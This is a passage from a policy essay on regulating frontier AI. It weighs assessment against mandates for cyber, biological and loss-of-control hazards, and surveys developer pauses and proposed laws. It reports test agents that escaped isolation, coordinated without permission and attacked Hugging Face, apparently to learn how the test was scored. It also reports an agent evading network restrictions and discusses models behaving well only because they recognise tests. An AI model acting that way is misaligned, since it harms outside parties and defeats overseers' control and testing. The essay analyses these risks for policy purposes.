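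Better risk modelling would also help, but the field is immature. Nuclear engineers break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify and limit the ways a system might fail, which they can't yet do for a general-purpose model in an open environment. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and the paper finds no consensus on what qualifies. Its proposals include independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and institutions to keep risk models up to date.

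### Reviews that run slower than the models

A five-year assessment cycle like the one for grid planners would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. A developer could therefore pass an annual audit in January and reach the top level before the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

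Rapid AI progress also makes detailed mandates harder to write. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported only transparency laws in 2025 because nobody then knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. An early law might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. A statutory list of approved tests would have the same problem today if lawmakers had to amend it whenever the tests became obsolete.

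A regulator could avoid both difficulties by tying assessments to events instead of dates. A developer would assess a model before training it, before using it extensively inside the company and before releasing it, and an agency would update the tests. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to avoid slow reviews in any tier, but it gives only limited support to assessment alone.

### Fixes that nobody has proved

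The best reason to stop at assessment is the lack of proven safeguards. A regulator who ordered a particular safeguard could lock in a bad one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made it harder to extract dangerous information from models, but users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes work on making society resilient to loss of control as "less developed" than work on biology or cyberattacks.

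But the regulator can require a result without choosing the method, by barring release until the developer shows that the model meets a safety standard. The ban might never end if nobody finds a safeguard that works. The rule would have to state what evidence would lift the ban. As with brick buildings, a mandate limited to a few models or uses could also produce evidence that assessment can't provide.

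### Which tier suits which hazard?

None of the AI laws described earlier sorts hazards into two tiers by the strength of the evidence. The table below applies the reasoning from the grid and nuclear cases, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably move an item.

| Hazard | Action to require now | Decision to leave at assessment for now | Evidence that would justify a stricter duty |
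|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Isolate agents during tests and limit access to the most dangerous capabilities | Whether to withhold a model from everyone | Signs that wide release helps attackers more than defenders |
| Biological weapons | Filter dangerous requests and protect model weights | Whether to withhold a model that has these safeguards | A trial in which a current model substantially helps people do the laboratory work |
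| Loss of control | Maintain a tested way to shut agents down and report near misses | Which deeper safeguards to adopt, and how far to slow development | An agent that evades its developer's monitoring or resists shutdown in real use |

#### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest for cyber risk. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI itself rated Astra "Critical", and a developer may gain publicity from calling its model powerful. But the rating also led to restrictions on a commercial product, which makes the rating more credible.

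In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

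The intrusion shows that agents can attack a real company without being told to, and that OpenAI's attempt to isolate them failed. It doesn't show that they could cause a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Any estimate of how severe the worst attack could be therefore remains low-confidence, even though the agents' ability to attack without instruction is well established.

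That is enough to justify compulsory isolation and access limits, which developers already know how to apply. OpenAI, for instance, reserved Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Withholding such models entirely is harder to justify, because defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses, and it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The way this evidence emerged also slightly weakens the argument that process rules will supply it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview from tests that it would presumably have run even if no rule required them. California's transparency law was in force throughout, but it might not have required a report of the intrusion, since nobody was hurt.

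#### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is mixed. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues then tested this kind of help in a randomised trial of mid-2025 models and found that novices with access to them did not do significantly better at laboratory work than the comparison group on the trial's main measure.

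A null result like this is evidence against a very large effect, but a trial can easily miss a moderate one if few people succeed. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 75 novices in each group, and 5% of novices succeed without AI. If a model doubled the success rate to 10%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

Developers' later findings concern stronger models and different users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding is consistent with the trial, since a state laboratory may benefit from advice that a novice can't use. But a result from mid-2025 can't settle what to do about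 models released a year or more later.

With this much uncertainty, the cost of each measure matters a great deal. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The filter would be worthwhile if that chance were above 1 in 5,000. If withholding the model would prevent the attack entirely but cost society $20 billion a year in lost benefits, the chance would have to be above 1 in 25. These invented figures show how demanding strong evidence before adopting committal rules can be justified for a ban on release but not for a filter requirement.

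For the more expensive decision, a regulator could require only assessment while it paid for a new trial with current models. It should state beforehand what size of effect would lead to restrictions and by what date it will have the result. Otherwise each new model would provide an excuse to call the last trial out of date.

#### Loss of control

Experts disagree most about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but it covered evidence published before December 2025. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind those from biology. The September coalition called the risks from the most advanced systems "plausibly existential".

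The Hugging Face intrusion can be interpreted in two ways. OpenAI contained the agents, so the intrusion was not a loss of control by the report's definition, and better isolation might have prevented it. But the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised and coordinated without permission, which is how people who worry about loss of control expect it to begin. The two interpretations rest on similar facts but differ on whether more capable agents would remain as easy to contain.

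Neither tier fits this hazard well. Regulators have no proven solution to require, and the test results an assessment depends on are least trustworthy here, because if a model had the goal of evading control, behaving well in tests would further that goal. No one can set a convincing upper limit on the loss, either. Under Weitzman's reasoning, a developer would therefore have to explain why the worst outcomes shouldn't dominate its decision. A duty to assess should at least require that explanation and give an independent expert access to the evidence behind it.

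Some simpler measures are worth requiring in the meantime. For example, developers should have to prove in regular drills that they can stop their agents. This would also help against a hacked agent or an ordinary software fault, so its value doesn't depend on a particular theory of how AI might escape control.

### What developers did, and what they ask for

Developers took some costly precautions in 2026 without a legal order. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported. After an agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

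In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

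These actions compare well with the record of California's building owners, most of whom did nothing unless a city made them. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped, and each company decided how long to wait and when it was safe to resume. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days also suggests how much competition limits a company that acts alone, though Anthropic could have had other reasons for choosing 14.

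OpenAI and Anthropic now both want binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked in September for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before a model's release. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports a similar endorsement by one of the company's top executives. Anthropic had already said in June that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Amodei compares the regulator he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

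Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines five elements for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators inside each company, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before they advance. Rep. Greg Casar thinks the proposal is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

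In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that any wording of the requirement would stop an unwilling company from satisfying it with an empty document. His example is Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53. Independent auditors would reduce this problem only if someone could reject a bad report.

The proposals to let the government stop a model also set a demanding standard of proof. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would let only the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act,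 which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the federal proposals had become law as of late November, according to Tam's summary, *United States*.

Such a standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, and the government could probably meet it for a hacking capability that testers had demonstrated. It would be much harder to meet for loss of control. Officials would have to prove that the danger was near, using tests that an AI model may recognise as tests and risk models that experts don't agree on. Until they succeeded, the developer could release the model. The NRC's backfit rule creates the same difficulty for floods. Amodei's thresholds would instead require the developer to provide the proof before going further, but Congress would still have to decide who sets the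 thresholds.
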